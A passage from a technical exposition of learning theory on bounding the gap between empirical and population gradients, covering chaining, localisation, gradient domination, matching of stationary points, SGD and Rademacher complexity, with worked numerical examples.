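| Spacing 0.01, linked to 0.1 | 201¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1 | 23.8/√n |
| Spacing 0.001, linked to 0.01 | 2001¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 2.7/√n |
| All finer nets together | | | 0.3/√n |

The sum is about 224/√n, so G ≤ t requires about 50,000/t² examples, with no smoothness term or logarithm of t. At t = 0.1 that is 5.0 million examples, compared with 7.9 million for the best single net with the same direction net. At t = 0.001 it is 50 billion, compared with about 120 billion. The saving is modest at practical accuracies, and a poor choice of spacings loses it. For example, starting with a spacing of 1 and halving it at each step would require about 23 million examples at t = 0.1.

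*Dudley's entropy integral* turns the sum over nets into a single formula. Let X_θ be a random quantity attached to each θ in a set K of diameter D. Suppose it is zero at some starting point and continuous in θ, and suppose X_θ − X_θ′ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ‖θ − θ′‖. Then

E[sup X_θ] ≤ 12√2·σ·∫₀ᴰ √(log N(K, ε)) dε.

The constant is the one in *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), which proves the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The library of about 30,000 lines took about 500 hours of supervised work, in which people planned the proofs and an AI agent filled in most of the detail. Textbook versions often omit conditions such as the continuity of X or leave the constant unspecified, which a formal proof does not allow. The library also contains the volume bound (1 + 2r/ε)ᵖ on the covering number of the ball, so a computer has checked both results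 used in the next calculation.

Fix a unit vector v and let X_θ = ⟨v, D(θ) − D(0)⟩, for which σ = L/√n. One ball of radius r covers the whole parameter set, so the integrand is zero for ε above r. Below r the covering number is at most (3r/ε)ᵖ, and the integral is at most

√p·∫₀ʳ √(log(3r/ε)) dε ≈ 1.42·r√p.

Dudley's bound is therefore about 24·Lr·√(p/n). Extending it to all directions v changes only the constant.

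This bound has no log n, but it has rL in place of τ. If rL/τ is 1,000, that makes it much worse than the single-net bound, which depends on this ratio only through its logarithm. The integral is loose at large scales because the assumption on the increments does not account for the fact that the gaps at two distant points differ by at most about τ√(p/n), whatever L is.

The remedy is to start the chain at spacing τ/L, the distance at which a change in the gradient can first be as large as the noise. If τ/L is below r, the first net has at most (3rL/τ)ᵖ points, and the ordinary union bound over them gives a term of order τ√(p·log(18rL/τ)/n). From there on the links have noise τ, τ/2, τ/4 and so on if we halve the spacing each time. The sum converges, and it is of the same order as the first term. Altogether, it is enough to have

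n of order τ²(p·(1 + log(rL/τ)) + log(1/δ))/t².

The cosine example shows that the remaining logarithm has to be there, at least when rL/τ is large compared with √p.

### A sharp sample size for bounded functions

Chaining has a longer history in classification, where the goal is to estimate the probabilities of all events in a class at once. For a class of VC dimension d, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original argument needs on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where ε is now the accuracy, not the net spacing. Dudley's chaining, with later covering bounds by Haussler and work by Talagrand, removed the log(1/ε) factor, and the resulting order is optimal.

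In October 2026 Alon and colleagues proved the corresponding result for functions with values between −1 and 1. The dimension that replaces d depends on a scale γ. A set of points is shattered at scale γ if there is a threshold for each point such that, for every way of labelling the points high or low, some function in the class is at least γ/2 above the threshold at each high point and at least γ/2 below it at each low point. The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ is the size of the largest shattered set. If it is d, then of order

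(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples make every sample average in the class accurate to within γ + ε, with probability 1 − δ. Without information about finer scales, no theorem can promise an error below γ in general. Earlier results had either reached an error of a constant multiple of γ, plus ε, with this sample size, or reached γ + ε with extra logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that for every γ and d some class needs this many examples.

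The theorem is about numbers and the gradient is a vector, but for bounded gradients the translation is exact. If every per-example gradient has length at most M, the functions

f(z) = ⟨v, ∇ℓ(θ; z)⟩/M, one for each θ in the parameter set and each unit vector v,

take values between −1 and 1. The largest error among their averages is G/M. So G is at most M(γ + ε) with the sample size above, where d is the dimension of this class. The statement requires neither smoothness nor a bounded parameter set.

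The theorem does not give p/t² for gradients in general, because the dimension d can differ from the number of parameters p and has to be bounded separately for each loss. For the cosine loss, p is 1, but d grows without limit as k grows. For smooth losses, the obvious bound on d comes from a net. Two functions that label a shattered set differently must be at least γ apart at some point, so 2ᵈ is at most the number of sets of diameter less than γ that cover the class. This gives a bound on d of order p·log((1 + rL/M)/γ). When γ is proportional to t/M, this bound brings back the logarithm of the target t that chaining had removed. The theorem therefore improves on chaining for smooth losses only with a better bound on d.

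It also does not cover the sub-Gaussian condition, because gradients with noise τ in every direction have length of order τ√p and no upper limit. Even if we cut them off at that length, M² is of order τ²p, and the sample size becomes of order τ²pd/t². If d is about p, that is about p times the sample size from the net argument.

### Localisation: a bound that tightens near the optimum

Every sample size so far is for the same accuracy t throughout the ball. Often the gap between the empirical and population gradients is large only far from the minimiser θ\* of the population risk, where the population gradient is also large. A bound that grows with the distance from θ\* then needs far fewer examples. Linear regression with standard Gaussian features shows the difference clearly.

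Let p = 1,000, let the label noise have standard deviation 0.1, and consider the ball of radius 10 around θ\*. Write x = √(p/n). By random matrix theory the gap at distance s from θ\* is at most about

0.1x + (2x + x²)·s.

To make this at most 0.1 everywhere in the ball, we need about 40 million examples, nearly all of them on account of points near the edge. Now suppose training ends at a stationary point of the empirical risk at distance s from θ\*. The population gradient there has length s, and because the empirical gradient is zero, the gap is also s. Hence s ≤ 0.1x + (2x + x²)·s, which rearranges to

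s ≤ 0.1x/(1 − 2x − x²).

This puts the population gradient below 0.1 with about 11,000 examples. An exact calculation for least squares gives about 2,000. The figure of 40 million came from requiring accuracy in a region where training would never stop.

Proving a bound that shrinks with the distance to θ\* requires peeling, which means proving a separate uniform bound on each of a series of shells around θ\*. Here each shell's outer radius is twice that of the shell inside it, and each shell gets an equal share of the failure probability.

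Dividing δ among the shells barely increases the number of samples required. If the largest radius is a billion times the smallest, there are about 31 shells, and dividing δ by 31 adds 3.4 to log(1/δ). By comparison, p·log(18r/ε) was about 8,800 in the worked example.

Xu and Zeevi (2020) state the argument in general form in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, and call it uniform localised convergence. If a bound holds with high probability on each set of the form "size at most s", then it also holds simultaneously at every size, with s replaced by twice the actual size and δ divided by the logarithm of the range of sizes.

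For gradients, Xu and Zeevi compare the noise at θ with the noise at θ\*. They assume that the change in the per-example gradient between any two points, divided by the distance between them, is sub-exponential in every direction with scale β. In linear regression with Gaussian features β is a constant, even though no single L works for every example. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all θ at distance at least 1/n from θ\*,

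‖D(θ) − D(θ\*)‖ ≤ cβ·‖θ − θ\*‖·(√A + A),

where c is a universal constant and A is (p + log(1/δ))/n up to a doubly logarithmic term. There is no log n, which they remove with generic chaining, a refinement of Dudley's method. There is no log(rL/τ) either, and the shells explain why. In a ball of radius s around θ\*, the noise in D(θ) − D(θ\*) is at most of order βs, and so is the largest change across the ball. The ratio inside the logarithm is a constant in every shell.

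This does not contradict the cosine example. The right side grows in proportion to the distance, and once β‖θ − θ\*‖ is well above τ, the earlier bound is smaller. A proof can use whichever bound is smaller at each θ.

The remaining gap is the one at θ\*, a single point that does not depend on the data. The gap's typical size is √(E‖∇ℓ(θ\*; z)‖²/n), which can be very small when the model fits the data well.

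Suppose the population gradient has length at least μ‖θ − θ\*‖. The localised bound guarantees that the empirical gradient is informative away from θ\* only if the gap it allows between the empirical and population gradients grows more slowly than this, which requires n to be at least a constant times β²p/μ². This condition does not depend on the target accuracy. Xu and Zeevi call the threshold sharp, citing linear regression problems that need this many examples before the empirical Hessian is positive definite. When n < p in linear regression, some direction u is orthogonal to all the feature vectors, so the empirical gradient does not change as θ moves along u, while the population gradient grows without limit.

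Centring the shells on θ\* is a weakness because θ\* is unknown, so we cannot evaluate the bound directly at a trained parameter. Using the bound there requires an inequality like the one for s above, which needs a population risk whose gradient grows with the distance from θ\*. A single centre is not enough if the population risk has many separate minima or a long flat valley.

Sattar and Oymak developed their version of the localised bound for data that are not independent. They want to learn how a system evolves, for example a machine whose next state depends on its current state, a control input and random noise, from one long recording. They minimise the squared error of the predicted next state. Consecutive states are strongly dependent, but they assume that the system is stable, which means that the influence of a past state fades like ρᵏ after k steps, for some ρ below 1. States m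 steps apart are then almost independent if m is large enough, and the analysis needs m of roughly

log(a constant × √(n/p))/(1 − ρ).

The constant depends on the system. When ρ = 0.9 and the logarithm equals 14, m is about 140, so a recording of T time steps counts as T/140 examples in the bound. The formulas for n still apply, but the recording needs m times as many time steps.

With n counted this way, gradient descent approaches θ\* at a geometric rate until its distance from θ\* is of order σ₀√(p/n)/α, up to a logarithmic factor. Here σ₀ is the noise level at θ\*, and α measures how strongly the population gradient points away from θ\*. Again, n must exceed a threshold, which is K²p/α² up to logarithms, where K is the rate at which the noise grows with distance from θ\*. For ordinary linear regression, Sattar and Oymak compare this with the error that the uniform bounds of Mei and colleagues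 and of Foster and colleagues would give, which is of order (σ + rC)√(p/n) for label noise σ and some constant C. As σ goes to zero, the localised error also goes to zero, but the uniform estimate stays proportional to the ball's radius r, even though n ≥ p generic examples with noiseless labels determine θ\* exactly.

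## What a small gradient gap implies for a trained model

How much we can conclude about a trained model from a bound on G, such as the one the ε-net theorem gives, depends on what else we know about the population risk R.

### From gradients to changes in risk

If training stops at a parameter θ̂ where the empirical gradient has length at most s, the population gradient there has length at most s + G. Once s is well below G, further optimisation hardly improves this guarantee.

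Gradient descent reaches that point in a predictable number of steps. If the loss is smooth with constant L, a step of size h ≤ 1/L lowers the empirical risk by at least (h/2)‖∇R̂‖². If the empirical risk can fall by at most Δ in total, some iterate among the first K has an empirical gradient of norm at most √(2Δ/(hK)). With Δ = h = 1 and G = 0.1, 200 steps are enough to bring s down to G.

A small population gradient does not by itself show that a point is near a minimum, because the point could be a saddle, a maximum or on a plateau. For example, suppose the loss is (y − φ(θ))², where φ is the logistic function, and every label is 1. At θ = −10 the loss is 0.9999, nearly the worst possible, but the gradient's magnitude is only about 0.00009. All examples are identical here, so G is zero and sampling error is not the cause.

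A bound on G also controls changes in risk. For any θ and θ′ in the ball, the segment between them stays in the ball, and integrating along it gives

[R(θ′) − R̂(θ′)] − [R(θ) − R̂(θ)] = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇R(θₜ) − ∇R̂(θₜ), θ′ − θ⟩ dt, where θₜ = θ + t(θ′ − θ).

If the empirical and population gradients differ by at most G along the line segment from θ to θ′, the changes in empirical and population risk between those points differ by at most G·‖θ′ − θ‖. For example, if G = 0.1 and training lowers the empirical risk by 0.5 while moving the parameter a distance of 2, the population risk falls by at least 0.3. The bound depends only on the distance between the initial and final parameters, however long the training path was.

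The Gaussian mean example attains this bound exactly. The sample mean z̄ is about 0.1 from the true mean m, and the gradient gap is also about 0.1. Moving from m to z̄ increases the difference between population and empirical risk by ‖z̄ − m‖², or about 0.01.

The gradient bound limits how much R − R̂ can change between parameters, but not its value. For example, adding a random constant that doesn't depend on the parameters to each example's loss shifts the two risks by different amounts but leaves every gradient unchanged. A concentration inequality at one fixed parameter bounds R − R̂ there, and the gradient bound extends this to the other parameters.

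If θ̂ minimises the empirical risk over the ball and θ\* minimises the population risk, the segment bound gives R(θ̂) − R(θ\*) ≤ G·‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ 2rG. For non-convex losses, however, an optimiser usually finds only a point where the gradient is small, and bounding the excess risk there requires an assumption about the shape of R.

### Gradient domination

The population risk satisfies *gradient domination* with constant μ and exponent a, between 1 and 2, if

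R(θ) − R(θ\*) ≤ μ·‖∇R(θ)‖ᵃ for every θ in the ball.

Every stationary point of R is then a global minimum. The case a = 2 is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Combining the inequality with the bound on the population gradient gives

R(θ̂) − R(θ\*) ≤ μ(s + G)ᵃ.

Foster and colleagues prove a version of this for any algorithm that works on the sample. Only the population risk has to satisfy the condition, which is useful because sampling noise can make the empirical risk violate it.

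With G of order τ√(p/n) up to logarithmic factors and s no larger than G, the excess risk is of order μτ√(p/n) for a = 1 and μτ²p/n for a = 2. Halving the excess risk therefore takes four times as many examples when a = 1 and twice as many when a = 2.

Which exponent a gives the smaller bound depends on the constants. If R is convex, then R(θ) − R(θ\*) ≤ ⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ\*⟩ ≤ 2r‖∇R(θ)‖, which is gradient domination with a = 1 and μ = 2r. For linear regression we can also take a = 2 and μ = 1/(2λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. With r = 1 and G = 0.1, the bound with a = 1 is 0.2. The bound with a = 2 is 0.005 if λ = 1 but 5 if λ = 0.001.

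Classification with the loss (y − φ(θ·x))² satisfies both versions without being convex. Suppose that the label is 1 with probability φ(θ\*·x), and write u = θ·x and u\* = θ\*·x. Then R(θ) − R(θ\*) = E[(φ(u) − φ(u\*))²] and

⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ\*⟩ = 2E[(φ(u) − φ(u\*))·φ′(u)·(u − u\*)].

The quantity inside the last expectation is never negative, because φ is increasing. If φ′ lies between c and C at every value u and u\* can take, the right side is at least (2c/C)·(R(θ) − R(θ\*)). The left side is at most 2r‖∇R(θ)‖, so we can take a = 1 and μ = Cr/c.

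For a = 2, the same right side is at least 2c²E[(u − u\*)²] ≥ 2c²λ‖θ − θ\*‖², so ‖θ − θ\*‖ ≤ ‖∇R(θ)‖/(2c²λ). Using this bound in place of 2r gives μ = C/(4c³λ).

For the logistic function and features of length at most 1, the constants are as follows.

| Radius r | μ for a = 1 | μ for a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 8.2/λ |
| 5 | 188 | 210,000/λ |

The smallest slope c shrinks exponentially with r, which is the plateau problem again. The other factor, 1/λ, is at least p for features of length at most 1, because the eigenvalues of E[xxᵀ] sum to at most 1. With r = 1, p = 100 and λ = 1/100, the bound for a = 2 is better only when G is below about 0.0015. Foster and colleagues therefore use a = 1 when p is large, together with a bound on G that does not grow with p.

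They list other models, including networks with one hidden layer, phase retrieval and matrix factorisation, whose population risk satisfies the condition with a = 2, sometimes only near the minimum. They did not know whether a = 1 also works for phase retrieval and matrix factorisation, among others.

### Matching stationary points one to one

If R is gradient dominated, it has no spurious minima, but R̂ may still have them. To describe all the stationary points of R̂, we also need its second derivatives.

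Mei and colleagues call R *strongly Morse*, here with constants s₀ and λ₀, if two things hold. The gradient of R is longer than s₀ everywhere on the boundary of the ball. And wherever inside the ball the gradient is no longer than s₀, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ₀ in absolute value. Near a stationary point, then, R curves clearly up or clearly down in each eigenvector direction. Under this condition, once G ≤ s₀/2 and the Hessian error is at most λ₀/2 throughout the ball, the stationary points of R̂ and R match one to one. Matched points have the same number of negative eigenvalues, so minima match minima and saddles match saddles. Their theorem requires

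n ≥ 4Cp·log n·max(τ²/s₀², τ⁴/λ₀²),

which is the sample size at which their uniform bounds reach those two values.

One way to see this is to deform R into R̂ through Rₜ = (1 − t)R + tR̂, with t running from 0 to 1. At any stationary point of Rₜ, the population gradient has length at most tG, which is below s₀. The eigenvalues of ∇²R there are therefore at least λ₀ in absolute value, and those of ∇²Rₜ are at least λ₀/2 in absolute value. By the implicit function theorem, each stationary point moves smoothly as t grows. Stationary points cannot merge, appear or vanish, and no eigenvalue can change sign, because each of these would require an eigenvalue to reach zero. No stationary point can leave through the boundary, because the gradient there is too large for a stationary point.

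The deformation also bounds how far the points move. Differentiating ∇Rₜ = 0 with respect to t gives a velocity of −(∇²Rₜ)⁻¹(∇R̂ − ∇R), whose length is at most 2G/λ₀. The matched points are therefore at most 2G/λ₀ apart. Mei and colleagues state a distance bound of the same form.

The match between stationary points can fail if the curvature vanishes. Let θ be a single number and the loss θ⁴ + zθ², with z standard Gaussian. The population risk R(θ) = θ⁴ has one stationary point, at zero. The empirical risk is R̂(θ) = θ⁴ + z̄θ², where z̄ is the sample mean of z. When z̄ is negative, which happens half the time, R̂ has three stationary points, a maximum at zero and two minima at ±√(−z̄/2), even though the gradient gap is tiny near zero. For n = 10,000 and z̄ = −0.01, the minima are at ±0.07. The mismatch barely affects the population risk, which is only 0.000025 at the new minima.

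A weaker condition is enough to describe the local minima alone. At every near-stationary point, the smallest eigenvalue must be either clearly positive or clearly negative, with no condition on the others.

### Gradient descent on a reused sample

The implications so far concern the parameter that training returns. Gradient descent uses the same n examples at every step, and a uniform bound also lets us follow its path. Each step is

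θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − h(∇R(θₖ) + bₖ), where bₖ = ∇R̂(θₖ) − ∇R(θₖ).

The sampling noise bₖ at θₖ acts as a bias in the population gradient. It need not average out over the steps, but ‖bₖ‖ ≤ G as long as θₖ is in the ball.

If R is smooth with constant L and h ≤ 1/L, then

R(θₖ₊₁) ≤ R(θₖ) − h⟨∇R(θₖ), ∇R(θₖ) + bₖ⟩ + (h/2)‖∇R(θₖ) + bₖ‖².

Expanding the square cancels the cross terms and leaves

R(θₖ₊₁) ≤ R(θₖ) − (h/2)‖∇R(θₖ)‖² + (h/2)G².

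The population risk therefore falls at every step until the norm of the population gradient is at most G. After that, the population risk can rise even while the training loss keeps falling.

Gradient domination with a = 2 turns this into a bound on the excess risk eₖ = R(θₖ) − R(θ\*). The condition gives ‖∇R(θₖ)‖² ≥ eₖ/μ, so

eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − h/(2μ))·eₖ + (h/2)G², and hence eₖ ≤ (1 − h/(2μ))ᵏ·e₀ + μG².

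The first term decays to zero geometrically as the number of steps grows. The second is an error floor of μG², which does not depend on the step size or the number of steps. With L = h = 1, μ = 5, G = 0.1 and a starting excess risk of 1, the floor is 0.05, and 30 steps bring the excess risk below 0.1. In the Gaussian mean example, μ is 1/2 and the excess risk at z̄ is exactly G²/2, so the floor is tight.

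With a = 1, the floor is μG and gradient descent approaches it more slowly. While eₖ is at least 2μG, each step lowers it by at least 3h·eₖ²/(8μ²), so gradient descent needs at most about 4μ/(3hG) steps to reach 2μG.

The floor comes from using the same G for every θ. Suppose instead that the gap is at most g\* + ½‖∇R(θ)‖, where g\* is the gap at θ\*. The same calculation then gives a floor of 4μg\*², which is small when the model fits the data well. The localised bounds of the previous section have this form for a = 2 once n is a large enough multiple of p. Xu and Zeevi use such a bound to analyse approximate stationary points and the iterates of gradient descent under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They show that it always gives a better result than a global bound.

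### Keeping the iterates in the ball

All of this requires every θₖ to be in the ball, which the shape of the risk sometimes guarantees. If ⟨∇R(θ), θ⟩ is larger than rG in a thin shell just inside the boundary, the empirical gradient also points outward there, so sufficiently small descent steps move θₖ back towards the centre.

*Projection* enforces the constraint by replacing any iterate outside the ball with the nearest point on its surface. Mei and colleagues did this in their experiments, with a radius three times the length of the true parameter. But the algorithm can stop on the boundary, where the gradient need not be small. When their runs failed to find a single minimum, the iterates had often ended on the boundary.

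*Regularisation* removes the constraint and adds (α/2)‖θ‖² to the empirical risk, where α > 0. Foster and colleagues show that for the classification loss above and for robust regression, some choice of α gives every exact stationary point of the regularised risk an excess risk of order √(log(1/δ)/n), up to logarithmic factors.

For the classification loss, the penalty bounds the norm of every stationary point. At such a point, ∇R̂(θ) = −αθ, so if per-example gradients have length at most M, then ‖θ‖ ≤ M/α. Let G be the uniform gap over the ball of radius M/α. This radius may be large, but the ε-net bound depends on it only logarithmically.

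Since ⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ\*⟩ is never negative for this loss, ⟨∇R̂(θ), θ − θ\*⟩ is at least −G‖θ − θ\*‖. Substituting −αθ for the empirical gradient and rearranging gives ‖θ − θ\*‖ ≤ ‖θ\*‖ + G/α. With α = G, the norm of θ is at most 2‖θ\*‖ + 1. The empirical gradient has length α‖θ‖ because of the penalty, so the population gradient has length at most G·(2‖θ\*‖ + 2), which is still proportional to G.

### Models with a provably simple landscape

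Mei and colleagues apply their theorems to three models by first working out the stationary points of R and then inferring those of R̂.

For the classification loss, they assume that

- the label is 1 with probability φ(θ\*·x), where φ is strictly increasing and has three bounded derivatives,
- the features have mean zero, are sub-Gaussian and vary in every direction, and
- ‖θ\*‖ ≤ r/3.

If n is at least a constant times p·log p, the empirical risk has exactly one local minimum in the ball with high probability. Gradient descent with a small fixed step converges to it geometrically from any starting point within 2r/3 of θ\*, at a rate independent of p and n. The minimum is within a constant times √(p·log n/n) of θ\*.

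The population risk R has no stationary point other than θ\* because ⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ\*⟩ is positive everywhere else. Outside a small neighbourhood of θ\*, the norm of ∇R exceeds the gradient gap G, so the empirical risk R̂ has no stationary points there. Inside the neighbourhood, the Hessian of R is positive definite by a wide margin, so R̂ is convex there and has a single minimum.

The constants in this theorem depend on r and φ, and Mei and colleagues do not compute them. They ran simulations to locate the threshold. For each pair of n and p, they generated 100 data sets with Gaussian features and ran projected gradient descent from 10 random starting points. They counted a data set as a success when the end points agreed to within 0.01. The success rate jumped from 0 to 1 as n/(p·log p) crossed a threshold, and the jump was steeper for larger p. The estimation error followed √(p/n), without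 the logarithm.

In robust regression, the loss is ρ(y − θ·x), where y = θ\*·x + w. The same conclusions hold if the noise w is symmetric and g(v) = E[ρ′(v + w)] is positive for every v > 0, with a positive slope at zero. If v = (θ − θ\*)·x, then ⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ\*⟩ = E[v·g(v)], which is positive for the same reason as in classification. The derivative of Tukey's loss is zero beyond a cutoff, so without noise an example with a large v would contribute no gradient. But noise whose density is positive everywhere and falls with distance from zero makes g positive at every v > 0.

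The third model is an equal-weight mixture of two Gaussians in d dimensions with identity covariance. The parameters are the two centres, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Swapping the centres doesn't change the loss, so R has two global minima. It also has a saddle where both centres are at the midpoint of the true centres, and Xu, Hsu and Maleki showed that it has no other stationary points. When n is at least a constant times d·log d, the empirical risk has exactly two local minima in a ball around the saddle. Each is within a constant times √(d·log n/n) of a true solution. The constants depend on the distance between the true centres.

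Mei and colleagues guarantee convergence with a trust-region method, which uses second derivatives to move away from saddles. In simulations with n/d = 6, plain gradient descent also converged only to the two minima.

They also study classification with more parameters than examples, where θ\* has at most k non-zero coordinates and the objective includes an ℓ1 penalty. Once n is of order k·log p, every stationary point is close to θ\*. Once n is of order k·log² p, the local minimum is also unique. They prove both results for bounded features and leave open whether a fast algorithm provably finds the minimum.

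### Convolutional networks, with a gap in the matching

*Understanding Generalization and Optimization Performance of Deep CNNs* (Zhou and Feng, 2018) extends the approach to convolutional networks. The network has several convolutional layers with sigmoid activations and a fully connected layer with a softmax output. The loss is the squared error, and the weights of each layer have bounded norm.

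The bound on G is of order β√(p/n) up to logarithmic factors, where β depends on the architecture and contains a product over the layers of terms such as d·b²(k − s + 1)²/(16q²), for d channels, weight bound b, kernel size k, stride s and pooling size q. When these terms exceed 1, β grows exponentially with depth. If n is large enough to make G² at most ν, a trained network with a squared empirical gradient norm of at most ν has a squared population gradient norm of at most 4ν, because the population gradient norm is at most the empirical gradient norm plus G.

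Zhou and Feng also prove that the non-degenerate stationary points of the two risks match, where non-degenerate means that no Hessian eigenvalue is close to zero. But the network they define has no such points. Adding the same vector to the last layer's weights for every class shifts all the softmax scores equally, which leaves the output unchanged. The risk is therefore constant along these directions, and its Hessian has zero eigenvalues at every parameter. Fixing one class's weights at zero would remove this redundancy, though others might remain. The transfer of approximate stationary points is unaffected because it does not require non-degeneracy.

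Both results need n to be large compared with p·β². Large networks have far too many parameters to meet this condition, unless a smaller measure of the set of gradients, such as its Gaussian width, replaces p.

### Learning to estimate a mean in context

The October 2026 analysis by Eppert and colleagues follows gradient descent on a reused sample of tasks. In each task, their small transformer has to estimate the centre of a distribution from c numbers, without being told whether the distribution is Gaussian or uniform. The average of the c numbers has a mean squared error of 1/c in both cases. For uniform data, the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers has a much smaller error, of order 1/c².

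Eppert and colleagues prove that slightly more than c tasks, on the order of c^(1+κ) for any small κ > 0, are enough for gradient flow to find, with high probability, a model whose error is (1 + o(1))/c on Gaussian data and at most of order c^(−2+κ) on uniform data. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of small steps. It first trains the weights that choose between two estimators, then the estimators themselves, on the same tasks.

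Comparing the gap with the gradient gives the number of tasks needed. For the version with softmax weights, the gradient that drives the choice of estimator is of order S/c, where the factor S shrinks as the weights approach 0 or 1. The gap is at most about S·c^(−1/2+β′)/√n for an arbitrarily small β′ > 0, up to logarithms. The ratio of gap to gradient is therefore at most about c^(1/2+β′)/√n, which falls below 1/2 once n is well above c^(1+2β′). Because S cancels in this ratio, the gap stays smaller than the gradient even as the weights approach 0 or 1, and there is no error floor of the form μG².

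The proof also requires the parameters to stay in a ball. As the weights saturate, the distance they travel grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the excess loss has fallen. A ball of radius order log c therefore contains the whole path, even without projection or a penalty.

In the experiments, training for 600,000 gradient steps on 8,000 tasks of 150 numbers each produced the predicted specialisation. These runs trained both parts of the model together, which the theorem does not cover.

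### Fresh examples at every step

Training that never uses an example twice, as in one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), doesn't need a uniform bound, because the bias bₖ disappears and only zero-mean noise remains.

Let σ² be the mean squared length of the noise in one gradient, and let Δ be the amount by which R could still fall at the start. With a constant step size h ≤ 1/L, the same smoothness argument bounds the average squared population gradient over n steps:

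average of E‖∇R(θₖ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(hn) + Lhσ².

The best h makes this √(8ΔLσ²/n). The squared gradient norm therefore falls like 1/√n, and the norm itself like n^(−1/4). *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Learning without Bounded Gradient Assumptions* (2019) proves the same rate, up to logarithms, for shrinking steps and without assuming that gradients are bounded. The bound applies only to the best iterate, though the theorem also shows that individual iterates converge, without giving a rate.

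Reusing the data gives a bound that shrinks faster with n than the one-pass bound does. If the noise has variance τ² in every direction, then σ² = pτ². For Δ = L = τ = r = 1, p = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the one-pass bound on the length of the gradient is 0.17. The ε-net theorem, with the sharper length bound, gives a G of about 0.05. Full-batch training can approach this bound if it runs long enough.

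The advantage is smaller under gradient domination with a = 2, where one-pass methods also reach an excess risk of order 1/n. Foster and colleagues compare the sample sizes needed for excess risk η when features have length at most 1 and vary equally in all directions. For small η, their approach, which reuses the sample, needs of order p/η examples, while the fastest one-pass method they knew of needs p/η + p^(3/2)/√η. For larger η, reuse and one-pass SGD both need about 1/η² examples, but the one-pass guarantee is for a randomly chosen iterate and holds only in expectation.

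Some theoretical work draws a new set of training examples at every step, which keeps the gradients accurate without a uniform bound. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023) analyse two-layer networks this way in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*. Their activation function has a kink, so the smoothness argument for a uniform bound would not apply directly.

Fresh sampling requires a new sample at every step. In the worked example with p = 1,000 and a target of 0.1, a bound at one fixed θ takes 116,000 examples and a uniform bound takes 2.5 million. Fresh sampling therefore uses fewer examples in total for up to 21 steps, and reusing one sample uses fewer after that.

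### Several passes of stochastic gradient descent

In practice, SGD often goes through the data many times. Each step then contains both the bias bₖ and minibatch noise. If σ² now denotes the mean squared length of the minibatch noise, K steps give

average of E‖∇R(θₖ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(hK) + Lhσ² + G²,

provided the iterates stay in the ball. K can now exceed n. With suitable steps the first two terms shrink like 1/√K, but G² stays. In the example with p = 100, n = 10,000, σ² = 100 and G = 0.1, they fall to G² after 8 million steps, or 800 passes. Further passes can reduce the bound by at most half.

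Lei and Tang's *Learning rates for stochastic gradient descent with nonconvex objectives* studies SGD for non-convex losses. *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization* (2021) cites it along with high-probability analyses that allow heavy-tailed noise, gradient clipping and momentum.

Later work uses algorithmic stability instead of a bound on G. Lei (2023) and Fan and Lei (2024) introduced the gradient version, *uniform stability in gradients*. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $\tilde{O}(1/n^2)$* (2024) sharpens their high-probability bounds with a tighter inequality for sums of vectors. Its gradient bounds don't require smoothness or gradient domination.

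## Bounds that do not grow with the number of parameters

The bounds on G from ε-nets are useful only when n is well above p. They guarantee nothing for a model with a million parameters trained on 10,000 examples. Foster and colleagues prove a bound on G that does not depend on p, for losses that depend on θ only through the product θ·x. For sparse problems, Mei and colleagues replace p in the bound with roughly the number of non-zero parameters.

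### Why a net cannot avoid p

By the volume argument, any ε-net of the ball has at least (r/ε)^p points, so the logarithm in the union bound is at least p·log(r/ε). Chaining doesn't remove this dependence on p, because it uses the same kind of net at many spacings.

For the classification loss (y − φ(θ·x))² with the logistic function φ, features of length at most 1 and r = 1, no per-example gradient is longer than 0.30. With p = 1,000,000, n = 10,000 and a spacing of 0.1, the union bound over the net bounds the gap only by a number greater than 6, which is over 20 times the length of the longest gradient.

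Most of that net is unnecessary. The gradient for example i is xᵢ multiplied by a number that depends on θ·xᵢ, so the training gradients depend on θ only through the n products θ·xᵢ. This means θ can move in a subspace of at least 990,000 dimensions without changing any of these gradients. A net of the ball has to cover that subspace too, because the net is defined by distances between parameters. The alternative is to measure how much the gradients can vary on the sample.

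### Random signs in place of the population

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of functions can correlate with random signs. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. Foster and colleagues define the *normed Rademacher complexity* of the gradients on a sample as

𝓡 = E sup ‖Σᵢ σᵢ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ)‖,

where the expectation is over the signs and the supremum is over the parameter set. Suppose every gradient has length at most M. At a single fixed θ the signed gradients mostly cancel, and the expected length of their sum is at most M√n. If some θ could line up the gradients with any pattern of signs, 𝓡 would be of order Mn. The ratio 𝓡/n shows where between these extremes a loss lies.

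*Symmetrisation* connects 𝓡 to G. The population gradient is the expected gradient on a second, imaginary sample z₁′, …, zₙ′ from the same distribution. Moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so

E[G] ≤ E sup ‖(1/n) Σᵢ (∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ′))‖.

Swapping zᵢ with zᵢ′ changes the sign of the i-th difference but not the distribution of the two samples. We can therefore multiply each difference by σᵢ without changing the expectation. The triangle inequality then separates the two samples, which contribute equally:

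E[G] ≤ (2/n)·E[𝓡].

The population has disappeared from the right side, and with it the need to control θ in directions that the data never reach.

Replacing one example changes G by at most 2M/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that change by a bounded amount when one input changes, G is at most E[G] + M√(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. This step uses no union bound, so it introduces no factor of p.

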